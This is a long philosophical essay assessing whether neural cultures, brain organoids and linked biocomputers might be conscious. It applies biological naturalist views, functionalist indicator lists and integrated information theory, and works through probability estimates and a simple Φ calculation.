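The philosopher Susan Schneider makes a stronger claim about existing biocomputers than the others do. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, she argues that chatbots say they have feelings because they learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, so their claims are not evidence of consciousness. Neural cultures and organoids, by contrast, are made of the same material as the brain, which is conscious, and share some of its principles of organisation. She writes that these systems have "at least a basic level of consciousness". Later in the article, however, she puts them in a "Grey Zone" of systems, including neuromorphic chips, whose status current science can't settle. Her argument better supports this second, much weaker claim.

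The table applies each proposal to a flat culture, an organoid and an ordinary chip.

| Proposed property | Flat culture | Organoid | Ordinary chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-producing metabolism (Seth) | Yes, in each cell | Yes, in each living cell | No |
| Prediction that keeps a body alive (Seth) | No body to regulate | No body to regulate | No |
| No split between software and hardware (Seth) | Yes in the cells, no in the electronics | Yes in the cells, no in the electronics | No |
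| Large-scale rhythms across membranes (Godfrey-Smith) | Synchronised bursts, which may not count | Some oscillations, of unclear importance | Only a model of them |
| A point of view from sensing and acting (Godfrey-Smith) | Very limited, and only in a closed loop | Very limited, and only in a closed loop | No, though a robot comes closer |
| Alternating electrical and chemical signals (Block) | Yes | Yes | No |
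| Material and organisation shared with the brain (Schneider) | Same material, little of the organisation | Same material, some of the organisation | Neither |

The flat culture and the organoid have nearly the same entries in the table, although Seth and Godfrey-Smith single out organoids. Only the rows on rhythms and organisation give a reason to worry more about organoids. Some organoids have produced complex oscillations resembling those in preterm babies' brains. Others, such as the ones Nadimi and colleagues stimulated, fired almost all at once, which is very different from a rhythm that shifts with a fly's attention.

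The kidney cells used as controls for DishBrain were alive, produced their own components and had no software separable from their hardware. They met two of Seth's conditions as well as the neurons did, yet nobody suspects that they felt anything. Cultured neurons, unlike kidney cells, signal to each other, but neurons in the spinal cord signal in the same way, and few people think a spinal cord is conscious by itself. Only the proposals about rhythms, a point of view and the regulation of a body could distinguish a conscious nervous system from other living tissue. For each of these, either a present-day biocomputer fails the test or it is unclear whether it passes.

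### Why being alive is not enough

Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, examines what he calls the biological requirement, the thesis that having experiences requires having biological states. He argues that it is especially important for deciding whether AI systems could be conscious. If it is true, systems without biological states, such as ordinary chips, have no experiences. But the thesis doesn't imply that everything with biological states has experiences.

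Seth leaves open what separates conscious from unconscious life, suggesting only that some forms of life may not need to combine many kinds of signal from the body and surroundings to survive. By that standard, today's biocomputers look unconscious. A culture on a chip doesn't have to find food or avoid danger, because the nutrient fluid and incubator keep it alive whatever it does. Seth describes organoids as an interesting test case for whether consciousness needs a body.

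To infer that a culture may well be conscious because it is alive, a biological naturalist needs another premise about what is enough for consciousness, or at least makes it likely. The simplest is biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious. This would include every neural culture, but also kidney cells and yeast. Seth explicitly declines to endorse it.

The biochemist Nick Lane, whose work Seth discusses, offers a more specific premise. He proposes that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane gives the cell a unified reading of how well it is doing, and that this is a physical basis for feeling. In complex animals, he gives a central role to mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, because they generate strong electric fields that might influence how neurons fire. He also thinks anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, which would explain how a deeply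 anaesthetised patient can be unconscious while their neurons are still alive. If Lane were right, a dish of healthy neurons would have much of what feeling requires, but so would many other cells. Lane therefore needs to explain why neurons are special, and the influence of the fields on neurons is still a conjecture.

Schneider assumes that the more a system resembles a conscious brain, the more likely it is to be conscious. This is a sensible way to think about other animals, which resemble humans in their behaviour as well as their nervous systems, but it is less reliable for tissue. An anaesthetised human brain resembles a conscious one far more closely than any organoid does, with the same cells and nearly the same anatomy, but its activity is different. The activity of an organoid's neurons should therefore count for much more than their origin.

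Godfrey-Smith's premise is easier to apply because it gives researchers specific features to look for: a network of spikes, large-scale rhythms that inputs can alter, and a link between sensing and acting. He expects consciousness to come in degrees, without a sharp beginning, so an organoid with a little of each feature might be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not conscious. Small size wouldn't rule out consciousness, since he takes flies seriously as candidates. But he offers the account as a hypothesis that probably contains some truth, and it would be a mistake to treat these features as proven to be sufficient for consciousness.

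A review article, *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, argues that scientists have been too quick to dismiss this possibility. It lists their usual reasons: organoids are structurally simple, they have no body and don't interact with an environment, and most neuroscientists consider consciousness in them unfeasible for now. That consensus depends on the other reasons, which are already weakening as researchers build closed loops and more complex assembloids. This is a good case for continuing to check, but it doesn't supply the missing premise.

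### How far to take Seth's comparison

Seth writes that people should be "more worried about the accidental emergence of consciousness in cerebral organoids" than in new language models. He presents this as a personal judgement, after conceding that emerging technologies might succeed where digital computers fail.

Seth's ethical reasons explain why accidentally creating consciousness would matter even if it is unlikely. A conscious system would have moral standing and might be able to suffer. Such systems might multiply quickly, and people might not recognise their suffering because it would look so unlike their own. Giving them rights would also make them harder to control or switch off. Seth concludes that nobody should try to create conscious AI.

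He wrote most of this about machines, and not all of it applies equally to organoids. The danger of overlooking suffering is at least as great for tissue that has no face or voice. The danger of a sudden growth in numbers is smaller, because anyone can copy a program in seconds, while an organoid takes months to grow, and losing control of an organoid is hardly a concern.

Whether organoids deserve more worry than language models also depends on probabilities. Suppose that only living things can be conscious. The probability that a system is conscious, once one learns that it is alive, is then:

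P(conscious, given alive) = P(conscious) / P(alive)

If someone thinks a sealed device has a 50% chance of being alive and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being conscious, then learning that it is alive doubles the chance that it is conscious to 2 in 10,000. But everyone already knows that cultured neurons are alive, so P(alive) is already 1 and the formula doesn't change the probability that they are conscious. Biological naturalism therefore lowers the probability that a chip is conscious without raising the probability that cultured neurons are.

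The view could also raise the probability that a dish is conscious by weakening a functionalist's reasons for dismissing it. A functionalist may rule out a culture because it can't share information widely among its parts or represent its own states, but these limits count less against it for someone who no longer believes that consciousness is a matter of computation. How much the probability should rise depends on what one thinks consciousness depends on instead. Lane's account might raise it a good deal. Seth's and Godfrey-Smith's should raise it only a little, because they have other requirements that present cultures mostly fail to meet.

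Whether Seth's comparison holds depends on how confident one is in his theory. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a language model a 2% chance of being conscious if life isn't required, and no chance if it is. They give an organoid a 1 in 10,000 chance either way. If they are 50% confident that life is required, the language model has a 1% chance overall, a hundred times the organoid's. The organoid becomes more likely to be conscious only if their confidence exceeds 99.5%. If they gave the organoid a 1% chance instead, the threshold would fall to 50%. Seth says that his case isn't watertight and that biological naturalism is a minority view. Ranking organoids above language models, as he does, is therefore reasonable only for someone who gives organoids a fairly high chance, or language models a very low one even if life isn't required.

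The comparison is more convincing as a claim about the future, and Seth seems to mean it this way, since he uses the word "emergence". Language models are improving at reasoning and conversation, which on his view have little to do with consciousness. But some changes researchers are making to organoids, such as closed loops and connections between brain regions, bring the tissue closer to what the biological theories require. A biological naturalist can therefore believe that no existing organoid is conscious and still expect the risk to grow as organoid research advances, but not as chatbots improve.

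### Two kinds of biological naturalism

All of this assumes the biological view is worth taking seriously. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel divides the view into two kinds and finds neither compelling, though he doesn't rule either out.

On the first kind of biological naturalism, consciousness requires some ability or large-scale functional organisation that ordinary computers can't achieve. Metabolism or self-organisation would matter because a system needs it to reach that level of sophistication. Schwitzgebel replies that a defender must show both that the ability is necessary for consciousness and that computers could never have it. Most of the leading scientific candidates, such as sharing information widely or monitoring one's own states, look like things a computer could do. If frogs are conscious, the defender must also claim that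 no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's behaviour and general abilities. Schwitzgebel sees no reason in principle to believe that, and thinks the trend suggests otherwise.

On the second kind, a computer could match a frog in all these respects and still feel nothing, because consciousness depends on fine-grained processes that the computer lacks. Schwitzgebel has two objections. The first, which he developed with Jeremy Pober, is that intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere in the universe out of many different materials, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if only beings built like those on Earth were conscious. Anyone who allows for conscious aliens made of other materials then has to explain why silicon chips are too different.

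Seth can reply that his view doesn't require carbon, and that aliens that evolved would be alive and so could be conscious whatever their chemistry. He also has a reason to draw the line at life, since he thinks the regulation of a living body explains why experiences feel good or bad. His answer depends on how strong that explanation is, and it is weaker if Kleiner is right that most of the relevant properties aren't unique to life. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth's article, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of. A biocomputer is such a hybrid, with cells and software each handling part of the loop.

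Schwitzgebel's other objection is that the second kind of view separates consciousness from psychology. Two systems could learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well while only one was conscious. Consciousness would then seem to play no important part in the mind. Godfrey-Smith can reply that brain rhythms do play such a part, for example in attention, even if a machine can get similar results by other means. Schwitzgebel tentatively puts him in the first group, but Godfrey-Smith's 2026 essay fits the second better, because he suggests there that biology may make only a fine-grained difference to intelligence but a large one to feeling. Block can reply that experience and the availability of information were always separate. The drawback of both replies is that they make intelligent behaviour a much poorer guide to whether something is conscious.

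The distinction also affects which systems a biological naturalist should worry about. If consciousness requires an ability that computers can't have, then today's biocomputers lack it too, since a lookup table with three entries could solve the hardest task on which cultures of human neurons have shown well-controlled learning. The first kind of view therefore implies that neither today's cultures nor today's chips are conscious. A case for worrying about today's cultures needs the second kind of view, and also the claim that the right fine-grained processes can produce experience in tissue that can do almost nothing. Lane's proposal about membranes comes close to that claim. Seth and Godfrey-Smith don't make it, which is consistent with their treating organoids mainly as a future problem.

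## The functionalist case that small neural networks are low-risk

A computational functionalist can also conclude that today's cultures are unlikely to be conscious, without considering whether the cells are alive. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues explain that, on this view, a system's material matters only because it affects which algorithms the system can run. They quote a remark that Swiss cheese couldn't run the algorithms needed for consciousness. If functionalism is true, neurons run these algorithms in every waking person.

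Most of what neurons do in a waking person involves no conscious experience. The brain unconsciously regulates hormones, stores the address of a childhood home and processes pictures that flash by too quickly for the person to see. So for a functionalist, learning that a device contains neurons is roughly as informative as learning that it contains transistors. The device could run the kind of algorithm that produces consciousness, but it may well be running something else.

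An algorithm, in this sense, includes the steps that turn inputs into outputs. Two systems can give the same answers by different steps, and Butlin and colleagues allow that only one of them might be conscious. A neural culture's score at Pong is therefore weak evidence for or against consciousness, and a functionalist has to look at how the activity in the dish is organised.

### A list of indicators

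Butlin and colleagues used several scientific theories of consciousness to compile a list of 14 "indicator properties". Each property is considered, by at least one theory or line of argument, either necessary for consciousness or part of a set that is sufficient for it. They consider a system a better candidate for consciousness the more of these properties it has, and they weigh each theory by the evidence for it rather than endorsing one.

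The list assumes computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. The team's follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents the method more formally. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the follow-up also argues that the method could accommodate non-computational theories.

The team wrote the list for AI, but none of the indicators refers to silicon, so it can be applied to tissue too. A low score is weaker evidence against sentience in tissue than in a chip. If functionalism is false, a culture with none of the 14 indicators might still feel something for biological reasons, whereas a chip might feel nothing even with all of them. A low score can therefore show that a culture is low-risk only to someone who accepts functionalism.

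### Is there a workspace in the dish?

In global workspace theory, the mind contains many specialised systems, or modules, that work in parallel and compete to put information into a shared workspace of limited capacity. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and so becomes available to all the modules. The workspace can also use modules one after another. For example, someone planning a dinner party might look in the fridge, remember what the guests like and then imagine how a dish would taste.

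A flat culture playing Pong has none of this, as far as anyone can tell. Its "motor regions" were the places where the software counted spikes, and the cells there had no special training or structure for movement. The electrodes delivered one kind of message at a time, so messages didn't have to compete, and there were no other modules to receive a winning message.

A single-region organoid has more structure, but it resembles a piece of one module. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* lists long-term memory, movement, evaluation, attention and perception as the systems a global workspace is supposed to serve. A ball of cortical tissue has no separate systems for these functions.

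Multi-region organoids, which include unguided organoids and assembloids, come closer to having a workspace because they contain different kinds of tissue, but joining those tissues does not make a workspace. In the four-part assembloid that models the touch and pain pathway, signals mainly pass up a chain from one part to the next. Butlin and colleagues point out that a one-way system can have modules and a bottleneck without broadcast, because broadcast requires information to flow back to the modules that supplied it.

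The usual argument against a global workspace in organoids is that they lack the necessary long-range connections. Savulescu and Sawai (2023), in *Animus*, write that global workspace theory requires long-range projections between cortical regions, which present organoids lack and which would not be easy to supply. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* likewise describes the workspace as depending on long fibres between cortical areas. *‘Consciousnessoids’* suggests that researchers could engineer the missing connectivity by building suitable assembloids.

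A functionalist should care mainly about whether the tissue has specialised parts, with two-way connections that let information from one part reach all the others, and no one has shown that any organoid has this. The length of the fibres matters much less. Human brains need long fibres because their specialised parts are centimetres apart, whereas an organoid is a few millimetres across and could in principle share information over short distances.

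### Representing one's own states

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. In the version that Butlin and colleagues use most, the brain must distinguish sensory activity caused by the outside world from activity caused by imagination or random noise. A monitoring process marks some of this activity as reliable and passes it to a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions.

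Supporters of these theories cite a 2006 experiment by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham. Volunteers identified briefly flashed shapes equally well under two conditions, but in one they more often said they had guessed. If the volunteers' reports were accurate, performance can stay the same while conscious experience changes. That is another reason not to infer experience from a culture's success at a game.

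Cultured neurons produce plenty of noise because they fire spontaneously, but it is mostly the electronics that separate this noise from the signal. A culture that monitored itself would need cells whose activity indicated whether other cells were responding to the electrodes or firing spontaneously. Researchers could look for such cells by comparing stimulated and spontaneous activity, but they would also have to show that this information helped determine the culture's responses.

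The same difficulty applies to a single-region organoid. In a multi-region organoid, one region might respond to another, but this alone isn't monitoring. A muscle, for example, responds to a nerve without representing how reliable the nerve's signal is.

### A model of attention

According to attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to control where attention goes, much as it uses a model of the body to control the limbs. When people look at an apple, the model represents them as attending to it but leaves out how attention works, which, on this theory, is why they believe they have an inner awareness of the apple. Under the theory, a system needs both attention and a model of that attention to be conscious.

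A neural culture playing a game or a single-region organoid on an electrode array has little use for attention, because the experimenter has already chosen the one signal that matters. A multi-region organoid that included tissue from the thalamus, which helps to control what reaches the cortex, might one day select between signals. An experimenter could test this by pulsing two inputs at different rates and checking whether the response to one grew as the response to the other shrank. That would be evidence that the organoid selects between signals, but not that it has a model that predicts and controls the selection.

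### Kosik's anatomical case

Kosik argues that these theories rely on well-organised brain anatomy and that organoids lack it. Higher-order theories involve large areas of cortex that combine information from elsewhere. The neural version of workspace theory involves hubs in the frontal and parietal lobes. Prediction-based theories need signals from higher levels to meet signals from the senses, and the layers of cortex where this might happen are poorly defined in organoids. Human organoids also don't reproduce the enlarged upper layers of the human cortex, whose dense local circuits do much of the cortex's computing.

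When Live Science asked Kosik for *'We can't answer these questions'* whether organoids would ever be conscious, he replied that, according to currently fashionable theories, "it doesn't even come close". But in his article, he expects the possibility to deserve more serious attention as researchers add robotic attachments, closed loops and more brain-like circuitry.

His evidence that the tissue has no well-organised pathway for information to travel back from one region to another should persuade a functionalist more than his evidence that it has no human-style frontal lobe. Savulescu and Sawai argue that function, rather than anatomy, matters morally, and a functionalist says much the same about consciousness. The missing frontal lobe therefore can't settle the question, since other tissue might do the same job. Without the return pathway, however, the tissue can't do the job at all.

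Kosik also doubts that cultures and organoids have learned anything. He thinks the Pong experiment showed only that stimulation can change connections between neurons, and that these changes had a tenuous relation to the stimulus and weak statistical support. He wrote this in 2024, before the grid-navigation study, whose fixed decoder and scrambled-data controls address part of the objection. His anatomical argument doesn't depend on this objection, since a culture could learn a simple task without having a workspace or monitoring its own states.

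### Spontaneous activity in multi-region organoids

*Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, by Christopher Wood and colleagues (2025), argues the opposite, but only for multi-region organoids, because Wood and colleagues accept that single-region ones may lack the integrated architecture that some theories of consciousness require. They argue that current organoids already broadcast signals on a large scale to some extent, and that this ability will probably develop further. They also cite markers of prefrontal and occipital tissue, though these are scattered rather than arranged in layers as in a real brain.

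Wood and colleagues consider it especially important that the activity is spontaneous. Scientists supply nutrients and scaffolding, but the cells form networks by following their own genetic programme, which in a fetus eventually produces a conscious brain. They therefore think the sceptic has to explain why the programme would stop short of consciousness in an organoid. They add that researchers can't consistently praise organoids as faithful models of brain development while dismissing one result of that development.

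Their argument from broadcasting is the most relevant one for a functionalist, but it conflates spreading activity with broadcasting information. Activity can spread through a whole network without making any particular information available to its parts. During some seizures, activity spreads through much of the brain and the person loses consciousness. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, describes the neurons in this state as saturated and unresponsive. To find a broadcast, researchers would have to show that one signal had prevailed over others and that several distant regions then carried information about which one it was. Synchronised waves don't show this, and the organoids that fired almost all at once when Nadimi and colleagues stimulated them look more like a case of activity spreading without a broadcast.

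The argument from development is also weaker than it seems. Wood and colleagues compare brain organoids with heart organoids, which start beating without being taught to. But beating requires very little anatomy, since heart muscle cells can do it in a flat dish, while pumping blood requires chambers, valves and vessels in the right places. If workspace theory is correct, consciousness is more like pumping than beating. A model can also be faithful in only some respects, so an organoid that reproduces how cortical cells form may be useful for studying disease even if it never connects those cells as a brain does.

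Kosik told Live Science that fusing regions into an assembloid represents more of the brain but with poor anatomy, and that the anatomy of unguided organoids is even worse. The organoids with the most kinds of tissue may therefore be poorly connected in the ways that matter for a workspace.

Even so, Wood and colleagues have a good case against sceptics who say that organoids will never be conscious, or won't be for decades, because those predictions assume that present limits on size and structure will last. The case against consciousness in today's organoids doesn't depend on those limits lasting. Wood and colleagues also grant that an organoid with mature networks could turn out to be an "empty house" with no experience inside.

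### Why a fly can do more with fewer neurons

DishBrain had nearly six times as many cells as a fruit fly has neurons, so anyone who considers such a culture low-risk because of its neuron count would have to say the same of the fly. Yet some functionalists take consciousness in insects seriously. Wood and colleagues give a larger figure for organoids, tens of millions of neurons, and note that the most advanced ones have more neurons than a cockroach.

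None of the 14 indicators includes a minimum size. Albantakis's "small network argument" is that a handful of neurons can often implement a theory's proposed mechanism. For example, two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent network meet the functional criteria of workspace theory. Supporters of the theory usually deny that such a network is conscious, but Albantakis replies that it is unscientific to add a size threshold only to avoid an awkward result.

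Albantakis works on integrated information theory, a rival to workspace theory, but the problem is real, and it affects how far workspace theory can be used to show that a culture is low-risk. Read cautiously, the theory describes what is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans and implies nothing about organoids. If it is instead taken to apply to anything with modules that compete for access to a broadcast, a very small system might qualify. A functionalist who wants to call cultures low-risk therefore needs to appeal to their organisation.

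The fly's abilities depend on how its nervous system is organised. It has separate circuits for sight and smell, and a nerve cord that coordinates its legs and wings. Paired structures called mushroom bodies link smells to reward or punishment with the help of dopamine-releasing cells. In the central complex, a ring of neurons tracks which way the fly is facing, and other circuits use this to steer. Hunger changes how strongly the fly responds to the smell of food. When the fly turns, its brain adjusts its response to the resulting visual motion, which helps it distinguish its own movement from movement in the world.

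A culture on a chip lacks most of this. The computer tracks the agent's position and heading, and the neurons have no competing needs that would make a signal worth following at some times and not others.

These differences matter on several functionalist accounts of consciousness. The neuroscientist Björn Merker's midbrain theory ties consciousness to a single model of the animal moving through its surroundings, weighted by its current needs. Colin Klein and Andrew Barron have used the theory to argue that insects have experiences. Another proposal treats open-ended associative learning as a sign of consciousness in animals. Such learning includes linking chains of associations and connecting events separated by a gap in time. Fruit flies can do both in simple tests, while in the best-controlled experiment on learning in human neural cultures, the cultures linked three signals to three moves.

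The evidence for the midbrain theory is disputed, and flies may feel nothing. If they do feel something, a functionalist would attribute it to how their circuits work together, and a culture with six times as many cells can lack that organization.

### The same standards applied to software

Engineers can give software many of the features that neurons in a dish lack. Memory stores information that a global workspace can retrieve. Models of the system's own perception or attention could meet the requirements of higher-order and attention schema theories. Having goals that can conflict makes the system an agent in a stronger sense. A functionalist should therefore look more closely at large software systems that combine these features than at any existing biocomputer.

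The table compares a flat culture with software on the main groups of indicators. The software entries are based mostly on Butlin and colleagues' account of what engineers had built by 2023 or could build with known methods.

| Indicator | Flat culture in a closed loop | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Yes, in the physical connections | Yes in many systems, usually only in the algorithm |
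| Organised perceptual scenes | No | Possible with known methods |
| Global workspace | None found | Yes, in purpose-built agents |
| Monitoring of perception | None found | Partial and disputed |
| Model of attention | None found | Experimental versions |
| Predictive coding | Possible but unproven | Possible with known methods |
| Agency | Minimal | Yes, in many learning agents |
| Model of how actions change inputs | None found | Plausible in agents that control virtual bodies |

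*Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* describes software that its designers built around a workspace and placed in a realistic simulated environment, with information from more than one sense. Both this agent and the culture that searched a grid for food act in a virtual world, but only the agent has specialised modules that share information through a limited workspace.

In 2023 Butlin and colleagues concluded that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in the same year the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. Both judgements predate today's much more capable agents, so they don't cover current systems.

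Butlin and colleagues look at how a chatbot works inside and, like Schneider, give little weight to what it says. So the functionalist's greater concern about software doesn't come from how well chatbots talk.

It may be hard to judge a system confidently this way. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions both whether conscious AI is practically possible and whether anyone can tell that a particular system is conscious. But an engineer can at least inspect every connection in an artificial network, while nobody can yet do that for a living culture as it plays a game.

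### Theories that a culture might satisfy

Some theories compatible with functionalism have much lower requirements. According to recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed to explain vision, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and experience begins when signals return from later stages to earlier ones. Neurons in a culture connect back to each other, so they have recurrence in a more literal form than most software does. A standard artificial network can imitate a loop by repeating the same calculation in successive layers, without any physical component receiving the effects of its own earlier output.

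The theory requires more than recurrence. In vision, the returning signals help the brain separate objects from their background and build an organised scene, but a culture that receives three pulse rates has no scene to organise. Lamme has also suggested a biological version, in which recurrence matters because it engages particular chemical messengers and receptors that help connections change. Cultured neurons might satisfy this version, which chips couldn't, but anyone who adopts it is no longer a computational functionalist.

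Agency is another indicator that a learning culture may have. Under Butlin and colleagues' fairly minimal standard, a system's outputs must affect its later inputs, and it must learn to produce outputs that serve a goal. The organoids that helped to classify Braille letters don't meet this standard, because their outputs didn't affect their inputs. The cultures that searched for food arguably do, since their moves changed the next signal and their choices improved while the decoder stayed fixed. It is less clear that finding food, or anything else, was a goal for the cells.

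These low requirements can have a large effect on a functionalist's estimate. Suppose someone is 60% confident in functionalism. If functionalism is true, they give workspace theory a 30% chance of being right and give a 5% chance to a simpler view, on which recurrence and learning are enough. They think a culture has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a workspace and a 90% chance of having recurrence and learning. The two theories then contribute the following to the probability that the culture is conscious:

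Workspace theory: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.018%

Recurrence and learning: 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 2.7%

The simpler view contributes 150 times as much, although the person considers it much less likely to be true. A functionalist who calls a learning culture low-risk must therefore be very confident that such views are wrong and confident that the culture has no workspace.

The simpler view would make many trivial programs conscious, which is one reason to reject it. A small recurrent network that a student trains to steer through a grid also has recurrence and learning, and for a functionalist its material makes no difference. Many people will find this absurd, but Albantakis's objection to arbitrary size thresholds applies here too, because a counterintuitive result doesn't by itself show that a theory is false.

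Experiments on brains provide better evidence, though they haven't settled the matter. In one study, monkeys moved their eyes to one place if they saw a faint stimulus and to another if they didn't. Activity in early visual areas depended on whether the stimulus was really there, while activity in the prefrontal cortex followed what the monkeys seemed to see, including when they responded to a stimulus that wasn't there. This supports theories on which consciousness requires more than local recurrence. But some studies of brain damage and stimulation suggest that people can see consciously without this prefrontal processing. If those studies are right, functionalists have less reason to think consciousness requires a workspace, and a weaker case for treating a culture without one as low-risk.

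## Integrated information and the attempt to measure consciousness in tissue

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, ties consciousness to physical cause and effect, so it belongs to neither the biological nor the functionalist camp. Under IIT, two machines that run the same program can differ in consciousness if their wiring differs. A culture of neurons could rate above a digital chip, but so could silicon with the right wiring.

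Most theories of consciousness start from what brains do when people are conscious, whereas integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists properties that every experience is supposed to have and turns each into a requirement about physical cause and effect. For instance, an experience is a single whole, so the system behind it must have effects on itself that don't reduce to the effects of its separate parts. An experience also contains some things and leaves out others, so the system must have definite borders. In the review *Integrated information theory* (2026), Barrett, Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues call the claim about borders a reasonable assumption but say it isn't obvious from introspection.

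### Two units, with and without a loop

In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) defined integrated information as the information a whole system generates by entering a particular state, beyond what its parts generate independently. In the current version of the theory, one cuts the system in every possible way and finds the cut that makes the least difference.

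Take two units, A and B, each either on or off. In a recurrent pair, each unit copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B will certainly be on. Now cut the connection from A to B and let a coin toss decide B's next state. The probability of the same outcome falls from 1 to ½, and the loss is:

log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

Cutting the connection from B to A also loses 1 bit. Every cut loses some information, so in this simplified calculation the pair has 1 bit of integrated information.

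In a feedforward pair, B copies A, but A gets its state from outside, which for the pair is like a coin toss. Cutting the connection from A to B still costs 1 bit. But the theory also considers cuts in the other direction, and removing B's influence on A changes nothing, because B has none:

log₂(½ ÷ ½) = 0 bits

The least disruptive cut has no effect, so the pair scores zero and doesn't count as a single system. The full calculation also runs the test backwards, measuring what the present state implies about the previous one, and keeps the smaller result. The theory uses this score to identify which systems are conscious. A second quantity, Φ (phi), adds up the integrated information in a system's internal structure and is meant to measure the amount of consciousness.

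### Dishes, chips and kidneys

A culture has recurrent connections, so it resembles the recurrent pair on a much larger scale, but an ordinary computer doesn't, even when its program contains loops. In 2024 Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analysed a very simple computer and found that it broke up into many small systems with little integrated information, whatever it was simulating. If IIT is true, a perfect simulation of a brain on such a machine would not have the brain's experience.

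Talavera and Ulmann, like Kosik, identify IIT as the only major theory on which present organoids might be conscious. On IIT, however, almost everything has some degree of consciousness, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Barrett and colleagues explain that, according to the theory, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any moment. Most of these systems have almost no content, and supporters of IIT call them "ontological dust". The important question is therefore how much conscious content an organoid has. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* reports that Christof Koch, a prominent supporter of IIT, doubts that any existing organoid reaches the theory's threshold, though he thinks a more advanced one might. The article puts the threshold at any Φ above zero, but Koch's doubt makes more sense if he meant a substantial amount.

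IIT therefore leads to a kind of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Other panpsychists reach this view by philosophical argument, and many think that the consciousness of a person or animal is built up from that of its smallest parts. They can say that a neural culture contains consciousness, but must say the same of the nutrient fluid and the plastic dish. It doesn't follow that the culture as a whole experiences anything, just as a crowd of conscious people need not have an experience of its own. To judge the culture, a panpsychist needs an account of how small experiences combine into larger ones. IIT at least has a rule for which combinations are conscious, but panpsychism by itself provides no such account, so it gives no reason to worry more about a culture than about a chip.

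The rule applies to any cell type. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, point out that under IIT a kidney organoid would be conscious if it met the same condition as a neural one. Supporters of the theory must accept this or hope to show that only neurons can meet the condition.

In a related objection, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a grid of simple logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is large enough, even if all the gates are inactive. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid would experience only empty space, with no sense of time passing, so a high Φ doesn't imply a rich mental life. Their reply makes the result less absurd, but it also makes Φ less useful to anyone deciding how to treat a dish of neurons. They also doubt that IIT can capture the capacity for suffering.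 Owen and colleagues are more hopeful, writing that, according to IIT, an organoid is in pain if its cause-and-effect structure resembles the one that corresponds to pain in a human brain. Nobody has worked out what that structure is, so even a reliable measurement of Φ wouldn't show whether a conscious organoid was sentient.

### One subject, several or none

Linked systems such as HIVE, which joins 15 cultures through digital electronics, raise the question of how many conscious subjects they might contain. Under IIT, a system is conscious only if it has more integrated information than every other system that overlaps with it. Each dish overlaps with the 15-dish system, so by this rule a dish and the whole system can't both be conscious.

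Suppose two linked dishes score 5 each, in made-up units, and the pair scores 3. Only the individual dishes are then subjects. If engineers strengthened the link until the pair scored 6, the pair would become a single subject, replacing the two. If small clusters of neurons inside each dish scored 8, only the clusters would be subjects.

HIVE is unlikely to be a single subject under this rule. The cut that loses the least information would probably run through the electronics, which carry much less between dishes than the connections within each dish do. The signals also pass through conventional digital hardware, which IIT says breaks up into small systems. That leaves either 15 subjects or a very large number of tiny ones. IIT puts all matter in some conscious system, so the number of subjects can't strictly be zero, but if the dishes break up into fragments with almost no content, none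 of those fragments is a subject to be concerned about.

A functionalist could instead count the 15 dishes as one subject. Workspace theory could allow this if each dish did a specialised job and the electronics shared information among all of them, because on that theory it makes no difference whether a message travels through an axon or a cable. The number of subjects could matter morally, because harming 15 may be worse than harming one.

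Owen and colleagues raise the same question about human organoids transplanted into animals' brains. Under IIT, the transplant might become part of the system underlying the animal's experience, in which case it would not create a new subject. Or it might remain a separate system with its own experience. They note that workspace theory has a similar difficulty, because whether a broadcast is "global" depends on where the system ends.

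### Why nobody knows a culture's Φ

Calculating the scores would answer these questions, but the number of possible cuts alone makes this impractical. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n units into two groups, which is 1 for a pair and 524,287 for 20 units. For the 200,000 neurons in a CL1, the number has more than 60,000 digits. The theory also requires a search over every way of dividing the system into units and time steps.

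Barrett and colleagues describe a deeper problem than a lack of computing power. The formulas for Φ require the probability of a system's next state given only its present state. At the scales researchers normally use to model brains, the next state also depends on earlier ones, and the theory includes no method for handling that. Φ therefore has no defined value for a brain. Researchers have calculated it only for toy networks.

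Researchers use substitute measures of integrated information on real tissue, but these measures disagree. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six candidates on simulated networks of eight units and found no two that agreed consistently. *Decomposing past and future* applied a related method to recordings from 31 neural cultures. It took the information that two neurons' past activity carries about their future activity and sorted it into 16 kinds. The analysis covered one pair of neurons at a time, so it produced detailed maps of each culture but no score for a culture as a whole.

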